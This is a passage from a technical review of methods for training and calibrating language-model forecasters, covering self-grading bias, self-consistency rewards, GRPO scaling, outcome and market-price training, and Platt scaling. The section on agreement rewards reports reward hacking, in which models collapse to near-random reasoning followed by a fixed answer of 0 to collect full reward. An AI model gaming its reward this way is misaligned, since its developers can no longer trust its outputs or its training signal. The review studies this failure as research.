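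In the main test, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer instead of letting the model choose, so the bias does not depend on a model having good reasons for its answer. The wording may explain part of the bias, because the prompt for the percentage asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. Presenting an answer as the user's reduced the models' overconfidence but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's and 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own.

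Ownership bias can harm a method that keeps a model's best answers, because it raises some grades more than others and so can change their order. It was strongest for some of the wrong answers, which models gave almost no confidence when they came from a user and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. The bias also matters for any fixed threshold. If a developer trains on every answer that a model rates at 80% or more, a bias of 16 points lets in answers that the model would have rated at only 64% had they come from a user. If the grades themselves become training targets, the model learns to be too confident.

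Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not train models on such grades, so these consequences for training are an inference. Their fix is simple: present the model's answer as if a user had written it before asking for a grade. This reduced ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average in their main test. The bias could also affect forecasts when a model has to commit to an answer first, which developers can avoid by asking for the probability directly. In Nel's test on Kalshi questions, each model answered yes or no before it gave a probability, and this may have added to its overconfidence.

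### Rewards for agreement and confidence

Some methods reward a model's answers for matching its other answers to the same question, instead of grading them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve each mathematics problem 32 times. They rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one, without checking whether that answer was correct.

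At first, the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set rose, roughly doubling at its peak. With two of the three training sets, this matched the accuracy of the same model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept improving it. As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement jumped, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

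*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of this behaviour. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model's reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the reasoning reached the right formula. In both cases the model gave 0 as its final answer, and it received the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

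Rewarding confidence directly has a similar history. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reported better reasoning from a reward that used only the model's own certainty. He and colleagues then compared majority voting with four such rewards on a small model, and all of them eventually failed:

- Majority voting and a reward for differing from uniform probabilities got worse gradually.
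- A reward for the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Two rewards for low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Even with the most stable settings they could find, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Careful tuning mostly changed when the collapse came.

The early gains depend on what the model already knows. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), confidence rewards help only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and is more confident when it is right. The benefit can extend unexpectedly to other problems. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems that it mostly got wrong, and each time it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously failed.

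These studies mainly measure accuracy, but their results imply extreme overconfidence. If confidence is measured as the share of a model's attempts that give the same answer, a model whose attempts all agree has 100% confidence, however many of its answers are wrong. In forecasting, accuracy might not reveal the collapse. If 29% of questions resolve yes, a model that learned to always say "no" would get the full reward for agreement and be right 71% of the time. If it also gave each event a probability of 0, its Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.206 it would get by always forecasting the base rate.

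### Why agreement spreads across questions, and what slows it

Calculations for a single problem explain why a model becomes more certain of its favoured answer, but not why it gives the same answer to different problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the shared answer to parameters that affect every answer. A change that makes the model agree with itself more on one problem is rewarded only there, while a general preference for a particular answer is rewarded on all of them. The collapse onto one answer disappeared when the researchers removed this shared influence and returned when they restored it. The collapse worsened as the training set grew, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small sets are safer.

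Penalizing change from the original model, rather than from the latest version, can also limit overconfidence. In the earlier example of sharpening, each round doubled the odds given by the latest version, so a forecast of 0.7 rose to 0.82 and eventually almost to 1. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, proves that if the penalty always refers to the original model, repeating the exact update has no further effect after the first round. The forecast would then stay at 0.82, which would still be too high if 0.7 was right.

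This protection depends on the strength of the penalty. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of β = 0.001. At that value, the formula for the best response to a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^1000, so even the first update could make the model nearly certain of that answer.

Another approach is to take the labels from somewhere other than the model in training. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three methods that rewarded a model by its own current judgements collapsed on two sets of mathematics problems, while a version with labels from a separate source stayed stable. A second version compared the model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version of it. This usually did better than majority voting on both wordings together, so the benefit came from the comparison, not just from having more questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest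 the simpler safeguard of stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Forecasters can do the same with resolved questions, but should track the Brier score and calibration as well as accuracy.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can also harm its calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined models that were rewarded for answers that were actually correct. Training raised the probability they gave to both right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between the two. Deliberately lowering entropy made the problem worse. This kind of reward encourages a model to find the right answer, but does not directly encourage it to state the right degree of confidence.

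### Filtering by confidence

A developer can also train only on the answers in which the model is most confident, instead of changing the reward. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that errors grow exponentially when models train on each other's output without enough real data. They also prove that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent this, even if all the training data are generated. In their setting, the original model scores several candidate answers to each question and stays fixed while later models train, so the standard for selection doesn't drift with them.

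*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection can have the opposite effect. It models the data as a bell curve, in one or more dimensions, and assumes that each round keeps only the samples closest to some target. The average then moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even if every earlier sample stays in the training data. After t rounds, the variance is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), where ψ depends on how the selection works. If ψ were 0.5, this limit would halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled.

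Their main experiments used image generators. When the filter compared new pictures only with real pictures of aeroplanes, aeroplanes soon dominated the training set. In a broader test on the same ten kinds of picture, each filter used a small, unrepresentative set of real pictures. After ten rounds, two of three standard filters had led to worse pictures than random selection (error scores of 115 and 116, compared with 106). On pictures of faces, which resemble each other more, all three filters beat random selection. Filters also helped when their reference pictures were representative.

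The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about the filter. Fu and colleagues use the confidence of a fixed model, while Qiao and colleagues use closeness to a target that represents only part of the data. Filtering by a model's confidence could resemble either case. It can remove errors without reducing variety if confidence is high for good answers of every kind, but it will remove rare correct answers if confidence is high mainly for familiar ones. An outside check must be accurate to be a complete solution, since *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the early gains from an imperfect check can level off or reverse.

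Neither proof is about calibration, and preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues tested this by keeping the half of each round's answers in which their model was more confident. After five rounds, its confidence was 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below after training on a random half. This was a single run with one simple filter, so the result is tentative, but its direction makes sense. For forecasts, such a filter would discard the questions on which the model gives probabilities near 50%, including close elections and split committee votes, where those probabilities may be exactly right.

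## Training on a model's own forecasts graded by real outcomes

A model can also train on its own reasoning and forecasts, labelled with real outcomes. If events it puts at 80% happen only 60% of the time, this training can teach it to lower those forecasts, but only if its forecasts vary between attempts at the same question. When every attempt gives 80%, they all get the same score, so the training doesn't push the model towards 60%.

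However, training on real outcomes can produce miscalibrated forecasts even when every label is correct, because some natural ways of turning an outcome into a training signal reward forecasts of 0 and 1.

### Keeping the forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an early version of the design in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long superseded, write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning on past questions from five forecasting platforms. They kept a forecast only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast at the time.

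This filter favours extreme forecasts. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a probability of 0.7, and the model forecasts 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. If the event happens, only the forecasts of 0.8 beat the crowd, and if it doesn't, only the forecasts of 0.6 do. Over many such events, 70% of the kept forecasts are 0.8 and 30% are 0.6. They average 0.74, so a model that imitates them will be overconfident.

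Halawi and colleagues saw this risk, so they discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to make the training target. In the example, the targets become 0.75 and 0.65, with an average of 0.72, so half the error remains. Every target is therefore within 0.075 of the crowd's forecast, and the model learned mostly to reproduce the crowd's probabilities. The method works only where a crowd has already made forecasts.

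Of the 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed the filter, and the team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. The complete system combined three forecasts from this model with three from a newer GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned. It had a Brier score of 0.179 on 914 later questions, compared with 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.149 for the crowd. The system was well calibrated, with some underconfidence near 0 and 1, and standard corrections didn't improve its calibration. But combining forecasts can offset overconfidence, so this result does not show that the fine-tuned model was calibrated on its own.

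### Ranking pairs of forecasts by their distance to the outcome

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained models without using the crowd's forecasts. Turtel and Franklin work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells forecasting models and whose staff also led the three later Turtel studies discussed below. The team had two small models, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each make two forecasts per Polymarket question. The two forecasts differed on 9,427 questions, and the team marked the one closer to the outcome as the better. They then trained the models on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other.

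As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same pairs but chose the preferred forecast at random. They tested every version on 2,300 later questions.

| Model and training | Brier score | Forecasts scoring below 0.05 | Forecasts scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, original | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4, random labels | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4, real outcomes | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |
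| DeepSeek-R1 14B, original | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, random labels | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, real outcomes | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |

The control shows that outcomes account for about two thirds of Phi-4's improvement and all of DeepSeek-R1's. Turtel and colleagues suggest that the news articles in the training prompts also helped Phi-4, regardless of the labels.

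One weakness is that they chose the date of the news by counting back 14 days from each question's resolution. Halawi and colleagues had avoided choosing dates this way because questions that resolve early tend to resolve yes, so the date gives a clue to the outcome. All versions received the same news, but training on outcomes could have taught a model to use this clue.

### Why ranking by distance rewards extreme forecasts

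Ranking forecasts by their distance from the outcome is not a proper way to score them. As an original illustration, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.4, and the model forecasts 0.1 on one attempt and 0.4 on the other. The event fails to happen 60% of the time, and 0.1 is then closer to the outcome. The lower of any two different forecasts for this event would also be closer 60% of the time, so this ranking favors a forecast of 0 over every other forecast, including the correct one of 0.4.

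Turtel and colleagues note that the Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalising large errors more heavily. Ranking two forecasts removes that protection, because the ranking records only which forecast was closer to the outcome, and squaring the distances does not change which one is closer.

The DPO formula shows how strong the push could become. Let w be the preferred forecast and l the other, let π be the trained model's probability of writing each, and let π₀ be the original model's. The loss for a pair is

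−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. If the lower forecast wins 60% of the time, the average loss is smallest when σ equals 0.6 for the lower forecast against the higher one. The bracket is then

log(0.6/0.4)/β = 0.405/0.1 = 4.05,

using the study's β of 0.1. Since e^4.05 is about 58, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of writing 0.1 instead of 0.4 by 58. A model that began by writing each equally often would end up writing the wrong one 58 times as often as the right one. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the factor in favour of the higher forecast would be about 4,800. With more than two possible forecasts the exact factors change, but the most extreme one on the likelier side still comes out ahead.

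Actual training stops far short of this solution, but the results are consistent with a weaker effect in the same direction. Brier scores below 0.05 (where the model gave at least 78% to what happened) and above 0.5 (where it gave less than 30%) both became more common after training, so the models' forecasts became more extreme.

That alone doesn't prove overconfidence, since better information can also justify more extreme forecasts. For Phi-4, the share of very good forecasts rose by 14.7 percentage points and the share of very bad ones by only 1.6, which suggests that the original model's forecasts were underconfident and improved by becoming more extreme. The study doesn't report calibration error, so we can't tell from it whether training made the forecasts too extreme.

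### How scaled rewards turn a proper score back into a ranking

Reinforcement learning can use the Brier score itself as the reward, which ought to solve the problem. But a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), can bring the ranking back. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each an *advantage*,

A = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates similar in size from one question to the next.

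With two samples, this division keeps only the ranking of the rewards. If the rewards differ by d, each lies d/2 from their mean, and their standard deviation is also d/2, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the size of d. The table shows this for forecasts of 0.1 and 0.4 when the true probability is 0.4 and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Scaled advantage of 0.1 | Unscaled advantage of 0.1 |
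|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | +1 | +0.075 |
| Yes | 40% | −1 | −0.225 |
| Average | | +0.2 | −0.045 |

Training with scaled rewards favours a forecast of 0.1, although 0.4 is the better forecast. The forecast of 0.1 scores better more often, but when it scores worse, it does so by a larger margin. Scaling removes this difference in margins, so only training with unscaled rewards favours 0.4.

The problem remains with larger groups. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that without scaling, the expected advantage in a group of G samples is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, so a proper score keeps its incentives. With scaling, training weights yes and no outcomes differently, depending on how much the rewards vary under each.

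Their formula leads to a simple result when the group is large and the forecasts lie close together around some value m. If the event happens, the Brier reward changes with the forecast at a rate of 2(1 − m), and if it doesn't, at a rate of 2m. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives yes outcomes a weight proportional to 1/(1 − m) and no outcomes a weight proportional to 1/m. For a true probability q, training then pulls the forecasts towards a target with

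odds of target = odds of q × odds of m.

If a model correctly forecasts 0.7, both odds are 2.33. Multiplying them gives the target odds of 5.44, or a probability of 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and the forecasts keep rising towards 1. If q is below 0.5, they fall towards 0 instead. The log score gives the same formula, so switching between these two proper scores would not help.

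Bereket and Leskovec observed this result in two experiments with the log score as the reward. In one, a simulation, a minimal model learned the probabilities of 20 categories of question from 10,000 random outcomes. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect certain activity in a cell.

| Experiment | ECE, scaled | ECE, unscaled | AUROC, scaled | AUROC, unscaled |
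|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, the scaled version ended at the lowest or highest available forecast for every category. Its results nearly match the earlier calculation for a calibrated model that trains on its own forecasts rounded to yes or no, although every label here was a real draw. Accuracy was 75% in the simulation with or without scaling, and 67% or 68% in the gene experiments, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the damage.

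In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on Polymarket events, many with more than two possible outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with Brier and log rewards, each with and without scaling. Scaling made both scores steadily worse during training but left accuracy about the same. By Murphy's decomposition, most of the decline was in reliability. Scaling made forecasts too extreme in their runs, but they prove that it can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between options when there are several. The researchers work at Georgia Tech and Amazon, so the finding does not rest on Lightning Rod Labs' experiments.

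### Training on 10,000 market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested scaled and unscaled rewards on real forecasts. They trained the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise outcomes.

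With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts on the test questions were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without scaling. Many of the forecasts with standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. On one question, the model described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0. The unscaled model had a different problem in that it sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish. Penalties for such text and about 100,000 extra generated questions reduced both problems, and 13.1% of the resulting model's forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 1.

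The Brier score and ECE on 1,265 later questions are more informative than the share of extreme forecasts, because a low share isn't evidence of calibration. *ReMax*, the other training method in the table, subtracts an estimate of the expected reward from the actual reward without scaling the result.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without scaling | 0.192 | 0.054 |
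| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained versions used the larger set of questions. With evenly spread forecasts, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03 on this many questions, so the market shows little miscalibration and the trained models only somewhat more. The models trail the market by much more in Brier score. If their probabilities were off by about 6 points throughout, correcting them would improve the Brier score by only 0.004, a tenth of the gap. Most of the remaining difference must come from discrimination, and therefore from information that was reflected in the market's forecasts but that the models lacked or did not use.

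### Five proper scoring rules as rewards

Without scaling, every strictly proper scoring rule has the same ideal solution. But training is finite, and the rules differ in which errors they penalise most. Turtel and colleagues tested how much this matters in a larger experiment that included the comparison of log and Brier rewards described earlier. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with each of five rules on 7,076 questions about news events, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same. They left out the usual penalty for departing from the original model because it would make the best forecast a compromise between the right probability and the original model's forecast.

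Besides the log and Brier scores, they tested the spherical score and two rules from the *beta family*. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). A beta rule has a weight function that sets how much errors count at each probability. Beta(1,1) weights all probabilities equally and is equivalent to the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 0.5.

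| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

Beta(8,8) improved calibration least, probably because of how it weights errors. The formula for its weight function implies that a small error near 0.5 is penalized about 1,300 times as heavily as an equal error near 0.1. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so a good forecaster would give many of them low probabilities, where this reward hardly corrects errors.

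The split into bias, information and noise shows where the improvements came from. Each figure is a share of the original model's estimated Brier score.

| Reward | Less bias | Better information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the total under every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, so they probably learned to stop overestimating the chance of yes. This may not help on other questions. The base rate in training, 27.0%, was close to that of the test, so a model that had only learned to expect few events would do well on this test but worse on a set like Wang and colleagues', where 62% of questions resolved yes.

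The main comparison used one training run per reward, but Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. Average AUROC was 0.740 for both, so the Brier reward's apparent advantage in discrimination disappeared. The log reward still had a lower average ECE (0.043 versus 0.066), but the results overlapped, as individual log runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 and the best Brier run reached 0.059. Across the seeds, the Brier reward still produced better information and the log reward lower noise. Average output length also varied with the reward, from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the models differed in computation as well as in their incentives.

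Questions with free-text answers need a further adjustment, because the model has to choose an answer as well as a probability. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model loses almost nothing by answering a hard question with "Unknown" and almost no confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* added a reward for correct answers, which cut such replies to about 4% of samples. This reward doesn't distort the stated confidence, because its size doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. Rewarding correct answers without the Brier score led to poor calibration.

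### Outcomes as a grade for the model's research

In most of these studies, the researchers choose the articles the model reads, and training affects only how it interprets them. Ye and colleagues instead let GLM-4.5-Air run its own searches during training and graded its forecasts of each event at several dates. Its Brier score on the Forecast-Dojo test, summed over all options, improved from 0.731 to 0.626.

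To test whether training had improved the model's search or its use of evidence, the researchers saved the articles that the original and trained models found and gave both sets to four models that could not search. All four forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. When both of these models saw only the question, the trained one still did better by 0.035, more than half of its advantage with articles.

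The outcome of one event can grade forecasts made on many dates, each based on different evidence. Training on 3,965 event-date pairs from 1,028 events gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for training on one date per event. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates give the model practice with different evidence, but they don't add independent outcomes.

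Training a model to forecast from fixed articles may not help it when it has to search. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which supplies the articles. When this version had to do its own research, it ran fewer searches, read fewer pages and had a worse Brier score (0.765) than the original model.

### Generated questions and outcomes resolved by a model

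Outcome-based training needs thousands of resolved questions, and researchers increasingly use language models to write them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a language model wrote from news published before each forecast date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the training, resolved the questions from later news. The reward was the unscaled log score.

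| Test set | Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 generated questions | Original | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | Original, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| | Trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| 293 Metaculus questions | Original | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Original, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| | Trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Taking the median of seven forecasts did not improve calibration on either set, so the original model's miscalibration was mostly an error its forecasts shared. Training on outcomes substantially reduced this miscalibration. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.045 on 500 questions and 0.06 on 293, by the earlier calculation for evenly spread forecasts. The trained model was therefore close to calibrated on questions like those it had trained on, but less so on questions people had written.

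The Metaculus result matters more, because models can affect the labels in the generated set. Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's mistakes add noise but cannot reward the forecaster for its own errors, since the resolver is not given the forecasts. They are right, but the mistakes can still be biased. If the resolver misses one in ten of the events that happen, a proper score trains the forecaster to predict what the resolver will record. An event with a true probability of 0.8 then gets a forecast of 0.72, and such forecasts would look perfectly calibrated on a test set labelled by the same resolver.

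Dropping questions that the resolver can't settle with confidence, as this study did, could cause a similar error. If 30 of 100 events happen and the resolver confirms all 30, but it can confirm only 50 of the 70 that did not happen, the forecaster would learn a base rate of 37.5% instead of 30%. *Future-as-Label* acknowledges that automated questions and resolutions may introduce biases, but training still improved results on Metaculus, so any such biases did not outweigh its benefits.

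All of this training used events that had already resolved. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead updated a model for eight consecutive days as new outcomes arrived, with the negative Brier score as the reward. When the researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, accuracy generally rose from day to day.

### Market prices as training targets

Prediction market prices can serve as training labels before the outcome is known. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), Levy argues that these prices are better targets than outcomes because they are less noisy.

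A single outcome is much noisier than a typical market price. At a true probability of 0.7, an outcome has a variance of 0.21 around that probability, while a price with a typical error of 5 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025. Matching that accuracy would take the average of 84 outcomes of similar events. Averaging over more events keeps reducing the noise in outcomes, but it doesn't remove an error that all the prices share. If the market always prices such events 5 points too high, a model trained on its prices will learn the same bias, and with more than 84 similar events, the average outcome becomes the more accurate training target.

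Levy tested how noisy outcomes affect training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model trained on the correct number. Another trained on a random draw of 0 or 100, with the correct number as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 problems, the version trained on correct numbers was right about 75% of the time and the one trained on random draws about 65%. A version rewarded only for using the right format reached about 67.5%, so training on random draws seemed to make the model less accurate than rewarding format alone.

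However, Levy used standard GRPO with scaled rewards, which by the calculation above would push the answers towards 0 and 100 even with unlimited data. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of noisy outcomes from the effect of scaling. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the scaling and accepts that this weakens the outcome-based results. In another experiment, models trained on real outcomes came to give every question 50%. Levy attributes this to noise, and scaling is a less obvious explanation there because it usually makes forecasts more extreme.

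Training on prices went better by the thesis's own measure. Levy used the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket markets and rewarded models for matching the current price. The smallest model's average score improved from −1.66 to −0.42, where higher is better, and passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.62. But this score measures agreement with the market, so the improvement shows that the model learned to imitate prices without showing whether its forecasts matched events.

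Imitating market prices would still improve most current models. When Ye and colleagues tested twelve models on Forecast-Dojo, the best had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. But training a model to match the price does not reward it for using information that the market lacks. Turtel and colleagues found some such information in their ReMax model, which was trained on outcomes. In a simulation of trades against Polymarket, its bets on questions priced between 40% and 60% won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (95% interval 8.0 to 15.7), although the market had a much better Brier score overall. Training on prices would have moved the model's forecasts toward the market's, even where the model was right to disagree.

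## Correcting a forecaster and checking whether training distorted it

Recalibrating a model's forecasts on resolved questions, for example with Platt scaling, can improve them without further training. It takes little compute and works on models whose parameters the user can't change.

### Fitting a correction to past questions

A developer should fit the formula to questions that resolved before some date and apply it to later ones. A random split could put one question about an election in the fitting set and another about the same election in the test set, so the correction would be partly fitted to the election's result. The developer should also refit the formula after changing the model, prompt or search tool, because the correction is specific to the whole system. For example, the curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on Nel's questions would lower a well-calibrated successor's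 forecast from 90% to 68%.

The gains in working systems have been modest. Murphy found no statistically clear overall improvement from recalibrating a searching agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the agent saw the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 when it didn't. A version that adjusted each question source separately raised it by 0.98 and 1.80 points. At an index near 70, one point corresponds to about 0.006 in Brier score. Murphy suggests the gains were smaller when the agent saw the crowd's forecast because that forecast already keeps its probabilities reasonable, which leaves less to correct.

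Murphy also tried pulling forecasts towards 50% when repeated runs disagreed. In cross-validation, which tests each setting on questions left out of the fit, the best setting was no pull.

The gain was clearer in *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The team averaged ten forecasts per question on 498 ForecastBench questions, then compared several corrections. The uncorrected averages had a Brier score of 0.1140.

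| Correction | Parameter fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed version of Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), a value taken from theoretical work on combining forecasts. It turns 80% into 92% and 20% into 8%. This fixed multiplier did better than one fitted on questions from a different set than the test questions. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, lost nearly all its benefit when it was fitted on a different set.

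Moving a forecast from p to p′ improves its expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to p′ than to p, so raising 80% to 92% helps only if such events happen more than 86% of the time. The team concludes that language models hedge too much, and suggests that training on human preferences makes them hedge. But averaging can also push forecasts too close to 50%, as in the coin game. The superforecasters' combined forecasts needed almost the same correction, with a best multiplier of 1.72, so the result is weak evidence that a single run of the model hedges.

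### What rescaling repairs and what it leaves alone

Igoe and colleagues applied Platt scaling to every model in their study of biological hypotheses. They fitted it on half of the questions in each of three fields and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The two Ibis0 models in the table are versions of Qwen3-30B that the team trained on experimental outcomes. Calibration error here is the team's smoothed measure.

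| Model | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
| Ibis0, Brier reward | 0.193 → 0.192 | 0.032 → 0.017 | 0.773 → 0.772 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 → 0.171 | 0.066 → 0.021 | 0.820 → 0.819 |

Half of the hypotheses were true, so a constant forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Both general-purpose models scored worse than that with their stated probabilities, but clearly better after rescaling. Telling them to start from a probability of 50% improved their calibration a little but worsened their discrimination. After rescaling, they were about as well calibrated as the trained models, but the classifier still had a better Brier score because it was better at separating true hypotheses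 from false ones.

These corrections required outcomes from the same field. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.08 on links between genetic variants and traits, but above 0.30 on drug effects and on the genes that cancer cells depend on, so a single correction for all three would have been wrong for at least one.

Calibration learned in training partly carries over to new fields. Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on a third. The classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the reduction in miscalibration achieved by training on all three fields, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. On two of the three omitted fields, their Brier scores were still worse than 0.25. The team acknowledges that even this partial success may be partly due to the design, because every field had a base rate of 50%. Sets of forecasting questions lack this advantage because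 their base rates vary widely.

### Learning from the crowd's forecasts and their spread

A correction can improve discrimination if it uses the question as well as the forecast. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a language model with about a billion parameters to make such corrections. It takes a question and another model's stated probability, and returns a distribution over what the probability should be. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures the uncertainty in that correction.

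The distribution is a mixture of five *Beta distributions*. A Beta distribution is a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.07. Both give a yes a probability of 0.6, so an outcome gives no evidence for one over the other. Dai and colleagues therefore train on both the log score, which compares the mean with the outcome, and a second term that compares the whole distribution with a histogram of human forecasts.

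On Metaculus, the histogram shows how much individual forecasters disagreed. Polymarket has only a price, so the team used the spread of prices over time. This is a rougher measure of disagreement, because a price that climbs from 20% to 90% as news arrives produces a wide histogram even if traders agreed at every moment.

The team collected 11,355 questions from the two sites. They trained on 7,824 that resolved before April 2025, chose settings on 1,917 from April to July, and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, forecasting without search:

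| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| New calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 |
| New calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |
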